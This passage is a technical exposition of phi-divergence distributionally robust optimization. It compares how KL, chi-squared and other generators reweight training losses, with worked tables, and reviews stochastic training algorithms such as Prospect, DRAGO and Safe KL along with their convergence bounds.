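Melbourne's table of moduli agrees with the second derivatives above once the scales match. Its values are the same as those below for KL, reversed KL and Vincze-Le Cam, twice as large for the two chi-squared divergences, and half as large for squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon, consistent with the generators Melbourne uses. The general entry, M^((α − 3)/2) on (0, M] for α < 3, becomes n^(k − 2) when M = n and α = 2k − 1. Melbourne's text mistakenly equates α = 3 with Pearson's chi-squared, when the general generator gives half that divergence.

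Every generator in the table has φ″(1) = 1 and is smooth for t > 0. The entries on zero weights apply to a penalty with fixed λ, not to a divergence ball.

| Divergence | Generator | Differentiability at t = 0 | Modulus on (0, n] | Modulus on the half-line | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cressie-Read, k > 2 | φₖ(t) | Twice differentiable, slope −1/(k − 1) | 0 | 0 | Possible |
| Pearson's chi-squared, k = 2 | ½(t − 1)² | Twice differentiable, slope −1 | 1 | 1 | Possible |
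| Cressie-Read, 1 < k < 2 | φₖ(t) | Once differentiable, slope −1/(k − 1) | n^(k − 2) | 0 | Possible |
| KL, k = 1 | t log t − t + 1 | No, slope −∞ | 1/n | 0 | Never |
| Squared Hellinger, k = ½ | 2(√t − 1)² | No, slope −∞ | n^(−3/2) | 0 | Never |
| Reversed KL, k = 0 | −log t + t − 1 | No, φ(0) = ∞ | 1/n² | 0 | Never |
| Neyman's chi-squared, k = −1 | (t − 1)²/(2t) | No, φ(0) = ∞ | 1/n³ | 0 | Never |
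| Jensen-Shannon | 2t log t − 2(t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | No, slope −∞ | 2/(n(n + 1)) | 0 | Never |
| Vincze-Le Cam | (t − 1)²/(t + 1) | Twice differentiable, slope −3 | 8/(n + 1)³ | 0 | Possible |

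## The same losses under different generators

Two generators can meet the same conditions and still assign quite different weights to the same losses. Part of this difference may come only from units, so a fair comparison first requires a common scale.

### Equal λ, equal first response

In *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020), the generator determines the shape of an investor's risk aversion, and a separate coefficient determines its strength. In the penalised problem, λ determines the strength, but equal values of λ mean equal strength only if the generators have the same φ″(1).

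On the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 with λ = 2, KL gives the largest loss 69% of the weight, and the chi-squared generator (t − 1)² gives it 44%. Most of this gap is due to scale, since (t − 1)² has φ″(1) = 2 and so penalizes small changes in the weights twice as much as KL does. Halving the generator to ½(t − 1)² removes this difference in scale and raises the share to 62.5%.

Matching φ″(1) works because the robust loss for large λ is about ℓ̄ + V/(2λφ″(1)), and the generator's behaviour far from 1 has no effect at this order. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) give this formula for rewards in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, so they subtract the variance term. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) requires only two derivatives and strong convexity near 1 for the corresponding result about balls.

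Gotoh and colleagues also measured the effect of a mild penalty by fitting a logistic regression with a KL penalty to 569 breast-cancer records and estimating its performance on new data by resampling. At λ = 5, the average log-likelihood was 1.1% better than with ordinary training, and its variance was about 33% lower. At λ = 2.5, the average was about the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40% lower. Choosing λ by average performance alone would give λ = 5 here, which achieves most of the reduction in variance. In the paper's portfolio example, the same rule would select no penalty, although λ = ⅓ lowered the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%.

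**Radii need the same correction.** Ben-Tal and colleagues use a radius proportional to φ″(1) for an approximate 95% confidence ball. For ten categories and 1,000 observations, the earlier radius of 0.0085 becomes 0.0169 for (t − 1)² and 0.0042 for the Hellinger generator (√t − 1)². In a small ball of radius ρ, the worst weighted loss is about ℓ̄ + σ√(2ρ/φ″(1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. Substituting each radius cancels φ″(1), so all three balls give about ℓ̄ + 0.13σ.

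*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives this worst loss correctly, but its formula for the weights omits φ″(1), so it holds only when φ″(1) = 1. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) avoids this problem by using the Cressie-Read generators φₖ, which satisfy φₖ″(1) = 1.

A common scale does not determine how large the ball should be. Gotoh and colleagues found that the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% led to very conservative decisions in their portfolio example, and they object that these levels are chosen without regard to the objective.

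### The third-order term

On the common scale, generators first differ in their third derivative at 1. For φₖ this is k − 2, so the conjugate near zero is

φₖ∗(s) = s + s²/2 + (2 − k)s³/6 + …

Put this into the dual and write the threshold as η = ℓ̄ + δ. As in the earlier KL expansion, M₃ is the average cubed deviation of the losses from their mean. The deviations themselves average to zero, so up to this order the dual expression is

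ℓ̄ + (V + δ²)/(2λ) + (2 − k)(M₃ − 3δV − δ³)/(6λ²).

The best δ is about (2 − k)V/(2λ). Substituting it changes the value only by terms of order 1/λ³, which leaves

**robust loss = ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) + (2 − k)M₃/(6λ²) + …**

If the losses have a long upper tail, M₃ is usually positive. When M₃ is positive, orders below 2 give a larger robust loss than chi-squared, and orders above 2 give a smaller one. The factor 2 − k is 1 for KL, 2 for reversed KL and −1 for order 3. The term is zero at order 2, which agrees with the exact variance identity for chi-squared.

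The same substitution gives the ratios. With dᵢ = ℓᵢ − ℓ̄,

rᵢ ≈ 1 + dᵢ/λ + (2 − k)(dᵢ² − V)/(2λ²).

For k below 2, the last term is positive for every example more than one standard deviation above or below the mean. KL therefore gives more weight than chi-squared to the hardest and easiest examples and less to those in between, while orders above 2 do the opposite.

For a ball of radius ρ, we add λρ to the robust loss and minimise over λ. The worst weighted loss is then

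ℓ̄ + √(2Vρ) + (2 − k)M₃ρ/(3V) + …

At k = 1, the formula agrees with the expansion for KL that *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derived from the cumulant generating function. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case expected loss under chi-squared is 2.592. For KL, the formula gives 2.613 and the exact value is 2.609.

### Four losses, four generators

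The losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 have mean 2, variance 3.5 and M₃ = 4.5. With λ = 2, the worst-case weights are:

| Generator | Loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 5 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.302 | 0.528 | 2.789 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 2.875 |
| KL (order 1) | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.155 | 0.694 | 2.957 |
| Reversed KL (order 0) | 0.087 | 0.105 | 0.134 | 0.674 | 2.966 |

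Each weight is a quarter of its ratio, which makes each row easy to check. For chi-squared the ratio is 1 + (ℓ − 2)/2, so the example with zero loss lies exactly at the cut-off. For KL the ratio is proportional to exp(ℓ/2). For order 3 it is √(ℓ − 0.539) for losses above the cut-off, and for reversed KL it is 2/(5.742 − ℓ).

The weights follow the pattern in the expansion. The losses 0 and 5, which are more than one standard deviation (1.87) from the mean, get more weight under KL than under chi-squared, and the losses 1 and 2 get less. The order-3 generator shifts weight the other way, except that the easiest example already has zero weight under chi-squared and can't lose any more.

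The robust losses also rise as the order falls, but by much less than the third-order formula predicts. The formula gives 2.69, 2.88, 3.06 and 3.25, but it is inaccurate here because λ = 2 is too small for the expansion when the losses span a range of 5.

Reversed KL gives the hardest example slightly less weight than KL does, so the largest weight does not follow the order. The reversed KL curve from loss to ratio is steeper above the threshold, but it also leaves more weight on low losses. For the weights to sum to one, the threshold must rise from 2.96 under KL to 3.74 under reversed KL, which puts it much closer to the largest loss.

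At λ = 20 the differences nearly vanish:

| Generator | Loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 5 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.2250 | 0.2375 | 0.2500 | 0.2875 | 2.0875 |
| KL | 0.2252 | 0.2367 | 0.2489 | 0.2892 | 2.0893 |

No weight differs by more than 0.002. The third-order formula now gives 2.0894 for KL, which is almost the exact value. Even under order 3 and reversed KL, the largest loss gets 0.286 and 0.291 of the weight, respectively, so the choice of generator hardly matters at this λ.

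### Is chi-squared gentler than KL?

People often describe chi-squared as the gentler penalty because its weights grow linearly with the loss and KL's grow exponentially. Raising the largest loss from 5 to 10, with λ = 2 again, gives the opposite result:

| Generator | Loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KL | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.965 |
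| Reversed KL | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.842 |

Chi-squared puts all the weight on one example, while KL leaves 3.5% on the others. The common description conflates how strongly a weight responds to a small change in a loss with how soon one example gets all the weight.

With the threshold held fixed, a small increase in an example's scaled loss raises its ratio r by the same amount under chi-squared and by r times that amount under KL. The ratio is therefore more sensitive to the loss under KL than under chi-squared if the example has gained weight (r > 1), and less sensitive if it has lost weight (r < 1). In the original example, raising the largest loss from 5 to 5.1 adds 0.008 to its weight under chi-squared and 0.011 under KL, after the threshold adjusts.

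Under chi-squared, a single worst example takes all the weight once its loss exceeds the next by λn, which is 8 here. Under KL this never happens, because each further increase in the largest loss takes less weight from the other examples. As the largest loss rises from 5, KL gives the worst example more weight than chi-squared does until that loss reaches about 9.2, and slightly less after that. With only two examples, chi-squared always gives the worse one at least as much weight as KL does.

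The comparison depends strongly on sample size. With 400 examples, 133 at each of the losses 0, 1 and 2 and one at 10, and λ still equal to 2, the outlier receives 1.4% of the weight under chi-squared and 17.2% under KL. Chi-squared would give the outlier all the weight only if its loss were at least 800 above the next largest, and at that gap KL would give the other examples almost no weight. KL's advantage in the four-loss example is therefore specific to small samples, though it can matter when the weights apply to a small batch or a few groups.

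Chi-squared is also preferable for **heavy-tailed populations** if we judge by which distributions a ball contains. *What's in a ball?* (2015) points out that a smaller radius does not exclude heavier tails. If an alternative distribution has finite divergence D from the reference, mixing a small fraction w of it into the reference gives a distribution whose divergence is at most wD, by convexity. This mixture still has the alternative's tail if that tail is heavier than the reference's.

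The worst case therefore depends on which tails have finite divergence. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like x⁻³ under the reference distribution. An alternative distribution whose tail falls like x^(−b) has finite KL divergence for any b > 0, even though its mean is infinite when b ≤ 1. Its chi-squared divergence is finite only when b > 1.5, so any such alternative with finite chi-squared divergence has a finite mean.

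*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about KL, whose balls can contain distributions with infinite mean even if the reference mean is finite. Divergences with polynomial growth, such as chi-squared, also inflate tail risk. They multiply the logarithm of the worst-case tail risk by a factor greater than 1, however extreme the tail event. In the example above, chi-squared can lower the tail exponent from 3 to just over 1.5.

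### Which part of the loss distribution matters first

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes the first effect of a small ball by its worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst weighted loss rises as the ball grows from radius zero. For a smooth generator, the rise is proportional to √ρ and the rate is σ√(2/φ″(1)). On the common scale, all smooth generators therefore respond first to σ, the standard deviation of the losses.

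Under other restrictions on the weights, the result depends on different features of the losses. The table applies the paper's formulas to the four losses before and after the largest rises to 10. Values can be compared only within a row, because the first row measures the increase per unit of √ρ and the others measure it per unit of ρ.

| Allowed reweighting | Sensitivity | Losses 0, 1, 2, 5 | Losses 0, 1, 2, 10 |
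|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth phi-divergence ball, φ″(1) = 1 | √2 × standard deviation | 2.65 | 5.60 |
| Variation ball | Half the range | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| No ratio above 1 + ρ | Mean minus smallest loss | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Mixture with the worst half, in share ρ | CVaR at α = ½ minus mean | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Mixture with the single worst example, in share ρ | Largest loss minus mean | 3.00 | 6.75 |

The third row is CVaR with α = 1/(1 + ρ), just below 1. Unlike a small α, which concentrates on the worst losses, an α this close to 1 only removes a little weight from the easiest examples. According to the paper, this sensitivity depends only on the low-loss side of the distribution. More precisely, high losses enter only through the mean, so the value still rises from 2 to 3.25.

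With equal reference weights, the standard deviation σ is at most half the range. The average of the worst fraction α exceeds the mean by at most σ√((1 − α)/α), provided αn is a whole number. For the worst tenth this limit is 3σ. Model A from the first example reaches it, since σ is 0.57 and the worst tenth averages 2.00, which is 1.71 above the mean. Reducing the standard deviation therefore also limits how far the average of the worst tenth can exceed the mean.

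The standard deviation treats unusually low and high losses alike, but the full robust loss does not. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) note in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that the robust form penalises only downside risk. At λ = 2, if the smallest of the four original losses falls from 0 to −1, ℓ̄ + V/(2λ) rises from 2.875 to 2.922, but the chi-squared robust loss stays at 2.875 because that example already has zero weight.

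An inventory problem in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows how much the choice of feature can change a decision. A seller uses 100 simulated demands, most of them small and a few very large, to choose an order quantity. Minimising the average cost leads to an order of 24 units. A chi-squared ball raises the order to 44, which shortens the upper tail of the costs caused by unmet demand. A cap on the ratios lowers it to 18, which narrows the gap between the average and the lowest cost but lengthens the upper tail. Measured by standard deviation, the order of 18 is less robust than the order of 24.

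Choosing between KL and chi-squared made no such difference. As the radius varied, KL, variation and a mixture with CVaR all produced the same set of order quantities as chi-squared, because the decision was a single number. The solutions differed in a portfolio problem with 30 industry indices, where the decision had many dimensions. The variation ball and the cap were each the most efficient at reducing their own sensitivity measure, and chi-squared ranked between them on both.

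When the data fall into groups, the standard deviation splits into a part between groups and a part within them. In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) use one ball for the weights of the groups and another for the distribution within each group. The leading effect of reweighting the groups depends on the standard deviation of the group means, and the leading effect of reweighting within groups depends on the average standard deviation inside them. If the four losses form the groups {0, 1} and {2, 5}, these two quantities are 1.5 and 1.0. For model A they are 0.57 and 0, so reweighting within its two groups would have no effect.

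## What the conditions buy when training a model

For any generator, computing the exact worst-case weights requires the current loss of every training example, but most training methods compute only a small random batch of losses at each step. Using a batch reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how sharply the weights change with the losses, which depends on the generator's curvature.

### Why small batches give biased gradients

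Finding the worst-case weights within a batch of m examples, and averaging the batch's gradients with those weights, only approximates the gradient of the robust objective. If m = 1, the only possible weight is one, so the step is an ordinary training step whatever the generator and λ. Larger batches reduce the error but do not remove it.

The dual shows that the batch robust losses average to at most the full robust loss. The robust loss is a minimum over the threshold η of an average over all the data. If every batch used the best threshold for the full data, the batch values would average to the full robust loss. But each batch uses its own best threshold, which can only lower its value. Stochastic gradient descent minimises the average of these batch losses instead of the full robust loss.

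For the chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)² we can compute the gap exactly. If λ is at least the range of the losses, each batch's robust loss is its mean plus its variance divided by 2λ. With random batches drawn with replacement, the batch variance averages (1 − 1/m)V, where V is the variance of all the losses. The batch robust losses therefore average

ℓ̄ + (1 − 1/m) V/(2λ),

which is the full robust loss for a penalty strength of λm/(m − 1). Training on batches of ten is then equivalent to robust training with λ 11% larger.

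Levy and colleagues bound the bias for three objectives, assuming convex losses between 0 and B. They also count the gradients needed to bring the expected robust loss within ε of its minimum. The counts below leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Objective | Bias with batches of m | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B/√(αm) | 1/(αε²) |
| Chi-squared ball of radius ρ | B√((1 + ρ) log m / m) | ρ/ε³ |
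| Chi-squared penalty | B²/(λm) | 1/(λε²) |

A full-batch method needs n/ε² gradient evaluations for any of these objectives, while ordinary stochastic training needs 1/ε². The bias bounds are tight up to constant and logarithmic factors when the loss takes only two values, as it does for model A.

Model A's subgroup makes up 10% of the data and receives all the weight under both CVaR with α = 0.1 and the chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.19. With random batches of 100, the average batch value is too low by 0.23 under CVaR and by 0.035 under the penalty. With batches of 400, the errors fall to 0.11 and 0.010. A batch with less than 10% subgroup examples has a CVaR below 2.00, but a batch with more than 10% cannot have one above 2.00, so the errors do not cancel. The penalised value changes smoothly as the subgroup's share passes 10%, so most of the error cancels.

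The gradient counts for CVaR and the penalty come from using a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator. It starts with the gradient on a small batch, then draws a larger batch of random size, with larger sizes less likely. It computes the gradient on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that size. Adding this correction gives, on average, the gradient for the largest permitted batch, although the expected number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. Levy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method based on sampled losses and gradients can improve on these two counts by more than logarithmic factors. For the ball, the best known lower bound is ρ/ε², which leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds.

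In their experiments, they trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One data set combined the 60,000 MNIST training images with 600 images of typed digits, and the other was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. Compared with training on batches of 50 to 5,000, full-batch training needed 9 to 16 times as many gradients on the digits and 27 to 36 times as many on ImageNet to come within 2% of the best objective value. With the chi-squared penalty on ImageNet, training took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full batch.

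The multilevel estimator has a better guarantee, but its gradients were too noisy for it to come within 2% on either data set during the runs. Plain batches were less biased than the bounds allow, and Levy and colleagues found that minimising the batch objective gave solutions closer to those of the full problem than they had expected. The chi-squared calculation suggests one reason, which is that a small change in λ often changes the trained model very little.

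Minimising the dual over η and the model's parameters together avoids the bias, because the dual is an ordinary average over examples when η is fixed. But this method's bound for the chi-squared penalty is 1/(λ²ε²), which is worse by a factor of 1/λ.

### Penalty or ball

A divergence ball produces the same family of weights as a penalty. Its worst weighted loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { robust loss with penalty strength λ, plus λρ },

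so the radius and the losses together determine λ. For chi-squared with no zero weights, the minimising value is λ = √(V/(2ρ)). As training makes the losses more equal, this λ falls towards zero.

The robust loss becomes less smooth as the penalty weight λ falls. Suppose that each loss changes by at most G times the distance the parameters move, and its gradient by at most L times that distance. Levy and colleagues show that the gradient of the chi-squared robust loss then changes by at most L + G²/λ times the distance. This bound is constant when λ is fixed, but if a divergence ball constrains the weights instead, it grows without limit as the losses become equal.

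For the pair of losses θ and −θ, with θ small, the chi-squared penalty gives a robust loss of θ²/(2λ), while a ball of radius ρ up to ½ gives √(2ρ)|θ|, which has a kink at zero. Other smooth generators also produce a kink when the ball is small, because the leading term in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* is a multiple of the standard deviation, which has a kink where all losses are equal.

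A ball also makes batch gradients noisier. Multiplying every loss in a batch by 0.001 leaves the ball's weights unchanged, so when the losses are nearly equal, tiny random differences determine which examples get the most weight. Levy and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient from a batch of size m falls like 1/m for the chi-squared penalty and for CVaR. They also show that for every batch size there is a problem in which the ball's gradient variance stays of order ρ.

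Minimising the dual of the ball-constrained problem jointly over λ, η and the model parameters is difficult, partly because the dual divides by λ. Li notes that the dual also has an unbounded domain and may not be Lipschitz. According to Levy and colleagues, Namkoong and Duchi found that this approach fails to converge in practice.

Levy and colleagues instead keep λ between ε/(2ρ) and B/ρ. The lower limit adds at most ε/2 to the objective, because the penalised part never increases as λ grows and λρ is ε/2 at that limit. They split the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower, train separately on each, and keep the best result. This gives the count of ρ/ε³. They add that modellers rarely know the right radius in advance, so tuning λ directly on validation data will often make sense.

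For balls defined by other generators, Carmon and Hausler need on the order of n/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² loss and gradient evaluations when the losses are convex. They add a small multiple c of t log t to the generator, absorbing λ into it. The stationarity condition becomes

ℓᵢ − η = φ′(rᵢ) + c log rᵢ + c.

If the left side rises by δ, log rᵢ rises by at most δ/c, because φ′ never decreases. The KL term thus limits the proportional change in every weight, even if φ is flat or has a kink. The method uses this limit to sample examples with weights computed at a nearby point and then correct for the difference.

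With a million examples, ε = 0.01 and the other constants set to one, the bound for Carmon and Hausler's method is about 2 × 10⁷ evaluations, compared with 10¹⁰ for the full-batch method. For a chi-squared ball of radius 1, the bound of Levy and colleagues is 10⁶. Carmon and Hausler's method is therefore most useful for large balls and for generators without a specialised algorithm.

### Prospect: a stored table of losses

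Larger batches reduce the bias, but on a fixed data set a method can remove it completely by remembering old losses. Prospect, the algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, stores the most recent loss, gradient and weight for each example, as hardness weighted sampling stores losses. At each step it draws an example i at random, computes its gradient gᵢ, and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

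n qᵢ gᵢ − n q̃ᵢ g̃ᵢ + Σ q̃ⱼ g̃ⱼ.

Here qᵢ is the worst-case weight computed from the stored losses, and the tildes mark stored weights and gradients. The last two terms cancel on average, so they add no bias. As the stored values become accurate, the first two terms nearly cancel for each example, which removes most of the noise. Prospect then updates the stored loss of another randomly chosen example and recomputes the weights.

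The Lipschitz bound on the weights makes the table reliable. As the parameters converge, the table's errors shrink, and the bound ensures that the errors in the weights shrink too. CVaR with no penalty has no such bound.

There is also a feedback loop to control. Inaccurate weights move the parameters in the wrong direction, which makes the stored losses less accurate. Mehta and colleagues add (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective, which pulls the parameters θ towards a single solution. Prospect then converges linearly, meaning that a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, for every λ > 0 if the step size is small enough. A faster guarantee holds if λ is at least a constant times

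G²/(μκ),

where κ is the generator's modulus on [0, n]. The number of steps is then of order (n + r̄(1 + L/μ)) log(1/ε), where r̄ is the largest ratio that the set of weights allows. If the weights can move freely over the simplex, r̄ = n.

The threshold for λ is of order G²/μ for the chi-squared generator, where κ is 1, and of order nG²/μ for KL, where κ is 1/n. The moduli given in the paper's main text would make both thresholds n times too low.

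The factor of n in the KL threshold comes from ratios near n, which bounded losses rule out. With that factor, λ would have to be so large that the weights would be almost equal, which would make KL impractical. If the losses stay within a range B during training, no KL ratio exceeds exp(B/λ). Capping the ratios at this value would not change the worst-case weights, and below the cap κ is at least exp(−B/λ). When λ ≥ B, the KL threshold is therefore at most about 2.7 times a constant multiple of G²/μ, however many examples there are.

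In their experiments, Mehta and colleagues set λ = 1 and μ = 1/n. Even the chi-squared threshold is then of order nG², so the fast-rate condition would fail unless the gradients were very small. Prospect nevertheless converged linearly on five regression data sets with 244 to 7,654 examples. With the CVaR set on a data set of concrete strengths, it reached a relative error of 10⁻⁸ in less than half as many passes through the data as LSVRG, an earlier method that refreshes all its weights only at intervals. Because of its bias, stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 stopped improving at a higher objective value for every learning rate.

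More accurate optimisation did not always lead to a better model. When predicting ratings from Amazon reviews, Prospect had a worst-group error of 77.38%, compared with 77.53% for SaddleSAGA, a competing primal-dual method. SaddleSAGA's result varied by 1.57 points over the last ten passes, while Prospect's was stable to two decimal places. When predicting income, stochastic gradient descent scored better on fairness across racial groups, even though its solution was less accurate.

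Mehta and colleagues also show that a penalty can sometimes smooth the problem without changing its solution. If all losses are distinct at the parameters that are optimal without a penalty, for a restricted set of weights such as CVaR's, those parameters remain optimal under a sufficiently small chi-squared penalty. This is because the gaps between losses are large enough to keep the weights unchanged. However, robust training often produces ties, where the result does not apply. For example, the larger of θ² and (θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = ½, where the two are equal.

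### DRAGO: moving the weights gradually

Prospect solves for the worst-case weights of its table at every step. DRAGO, a later algorithm from Mehta and colleagues, treats training as a game between the parameters and the weights. At each step, the parameters move to reduce the weighted loss, and then the weights shift towards examples with high losses. The penalty and a second term that discourages large moves limit this shift.

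DRAGO divides the n training examples into blocks of b and refreshes the stored losses and gradients one block at a time, in a fixed order, so no stored value is more than about n/b steps old. Another term in the parameter update keeps the new parameters close to those from the last n/b steps, where DRAGO computed the stored values. This limits how far the stored losses and gradients can be from their current values.

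For a penalty that has modulus 1 in the Euclidean norm before multiplication by λ, DRAGO needs on the order of

( n/b + r̄L/μ + (n/b) √(nG²/(μλ)) ) log(1/ε)

steps. The KL penalty has exactly this modulus. The chi-squared penalty's modulus is n times larger, so λ effectively counts n times as much and the square root becomes √(G²/(μλ)). With 10,000 examples, that term is 100 times larger for KL than for chi-squared.

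The modulus therefore affects DRAGO's bound only through a square root, and the bound holds for every positive λ. In the paper's comparison, Prospect's bound for small λ includes a term that grows like 1/λ³, while DRAGO's grows like 1/√λ. At λ = 0 the objective is no longer smooth, and DRAGO needs a modified analysis, which gives a slower rate.

On kin8nm, a regression data set with 6,553 examples, DRAGO reduced the gap to the optimum to 10⁻⁷ of its starting value in one second, while LSVRG reached only 10⁻². Another experiment classified emotions in 8,000 short texts with λ set to 1, 0.01 and 0.001. Within four seconds, DRAGO reduced the gap to nearly 10⁻⁵ of its starting value, and the gaps for LSVRG and stochastic gradient descent were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

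The speed advantage depends on gradients being quick to compute. DRAGO's large blocks suited these small linear models, but on one data set a single block held almost 2,000 examples, so every step required many gradients. Each gradient takes much longer to compute for a neural network, so the comparison could come out differently there.

### Neural networks and other non-convex models

The guarantees above require convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. In that case, the usual goal is to find a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε. Jin and colleagues find such a point using on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, the same rate as for ordinary smooth non-convex training.

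Minimising the dual over η and the parameters together means that batches give unbiased gradients. The assumptions are the limits G and L on each loss and its gradient, a variance of at most σ² in the losses at every setting of the parameters, and a smooth conjugate φ∗, meaning that the slope of φ∗ changes at a rate of at most some constant M.

Even then, the joint function of η and the parameters is not smooth. With η fixed, the ratios need not average to one. If η is far too low and the ratios average 100, the curvature of each loss counts up to 100 times as much. But the slope of the dual in η is one minus the average ratio, or −99 here, so the high curvature comes with a large gradient. Jin and colleagues prove that, once η has been rescaled by G, the gradient changes locally at a rate of at most

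L + 2G²M/λ + (L/G) × (norm of the gradient).

The gradient noise has a similar bound that grows with the gradient. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from these two properties in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which addresses the same problem.

The algorithm handles both difficulties with normalised momentum. It keeps a running average of past gradients, which reduces the noise, and uses that average to set the direction of each step. The step length is fixed, so a very large gradient cannot make the step larger.

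The robust loss is smooth under Jin and colleagues' assumptions, although they also describe it as non-smooth. When η is optimal, the ratios average to one, and the Lipschitz bound on the weights ensures that the gradient of the robust loss changes at a rate of at most L + GM·G/λ, whether or not the losses are convex. Their counterexample fixes η at zero and uses a loss that grows like x², which violates their assumption that the losses are Lipschitz. The lack of smoothness comes from optimising η and the parameters together.

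A conjugate that is smooth with constant M corresponds to a generator that is strongly convex with modulus 1/M on the whole half-line. Chi-squared satisfies this condition with M = 1, smoothed CVaR with M = 1/(4α), and KL-regularised CVaR with M = 1/α.

Plain KL fails the smoothness condition because the second derivative of its conjugate is eˢ, which is unbounded. If the losses lie in a range of width B and η stays within that range, the scaled loss is at most B/λ, so the bound M on the second derivative can be exp(B/λ). But the number of gradients in Jin and colleagues' guarantee grows like M³ when M is large. At B/λ = 10, M is about 22,000 and M³ is about 10¹³, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

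This exclusion again comes from fixing η, not from the KL robust loss. The KL weights change by at most (largest change in loss)/λ in total absolute value, so the gradient of the KL robust loss changes at a rate of at most L + G²/λ, even for an unbounded population, as long as the robust loss is finite. Smoothness would therefore not be a problem for a method that could compute the softmax exactly, but the problem arises with batches because the softmax's denominator is unknown.

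Jin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a chi-squared penalty and λ = 0.1. On age prediction from photographs, normalised momentum converged after 25 epochs, while plain stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100. On unbalanced CIFAR-10, they compared normalised momentum with stochastic gradient descent that also used momentum. Test accuracy was higher with normalisation in all ten classes, and rose from 44.8% to 49.8% in the worst class. These tests support fixed-length steps for the chi-squared penalty but give no evidence about KL.

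Smoothed CVaR needs no normalisation, because its ratios cannot exceed 1/α. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent then also takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations. For non-convex losses with a hard constraint, *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm whose work per step does not depend on the size of the data set. The algorithm also covers smoothed CVaR.

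### Making KL fit the assumption

One way to bring KL within these guarantees is to change its generator only at large ratios. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, propose the "Safe KL" divergence, whose ratio at scaled loss s is

r = eˢ/(1 + αeˢ).

For small α, the weight eˢ/(1 + αeˢ) is close to the KL ratio eˢ, but it never exceeds 1/α. The conjugate is (1/α) log(1 + αeˢ) − 1 instead of an exponential, so it grows only linearly for large s. Batches give unbiased gradients of the joint dual, and each example's gradient has a weight of at most 1/α.

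Safe KL is the same divergence as Jin and colleagues' smoothed CVaR, apart from a constant, because the two generators differ only by a linear function of t. Jin and colleagues set α to the fraction of worst losses they want to target, whereas Gladin and colleagues make it small to approximate KL. Gladin and colleagues give the modulus of strong convexity as α, which is correct but smaller than necessary, since the generator's smallest curvature is 4α.

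For model A with λ = 1, KL gives the subgroup 42.6% of the weight. Safe KL gives it 41.7% with α = 0.01 and 34.4% with α = 0.1. In general, when α times the largest KL ratio is less than 1, the robust loss is too low by at most λ times that product, after removing the constant. With an outlier whose KL ratio is 1,000, an accurate approximation would therefore need α well below 0.001.

A small α brings back some of KL's instability. For convex losses, Gladin and colleagues bound the error after T steps by a term of order 1/(α√T) plus a term of order α. Choosing α of order T^(−1/4) minimizes this bound, giving a total error of the same order. Reaching accuracy ε for KL itself then takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. If the objective is instead Safe KL with a fixed α, it takes only on the order of 1/ε² steps. Using that objective may be reasonable, because the cap on the ratios also limits the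 influence of a mislabelled example.

Gladin and colleagues report performance competitive with specialised methods on several robust training problems and on optimal transport, and their method avoids numerical overflow.

### Faster rates from weaker conditions

Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, replace strong convexity of the penalty with a weaker condition. It concerns weights that fall short of the maximum objective by some amount. The gradient there, after allowing for the constraints on the weights, must be at least a constant times

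(shortfall)^a, for some a between 0 and 1.

A strongly convex penalty satisfies this condition with a = ½, by the same inequality that earlier bounded the distance to the worst-case weights. On the simplex, a penalty that is only convex satisfies it with a = 1. Training on n examples takes on the order of √n/ε² sampled gradients when a ≤ ½ and √n/ε^(4a) when a is larger. Moving from a strongly convex penalty to one that is only convex therefore raises the number from order √n/ε² to order √n/ε⁴.

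Cressie-Read generators of order k > 2 are useful intermediate cases. They have no positive modulus of strong convexity at zero, but the power inequality behind their Hölder bound gives a = 1 − 1/k. At order 3 the count is √n/ε^(8/3).

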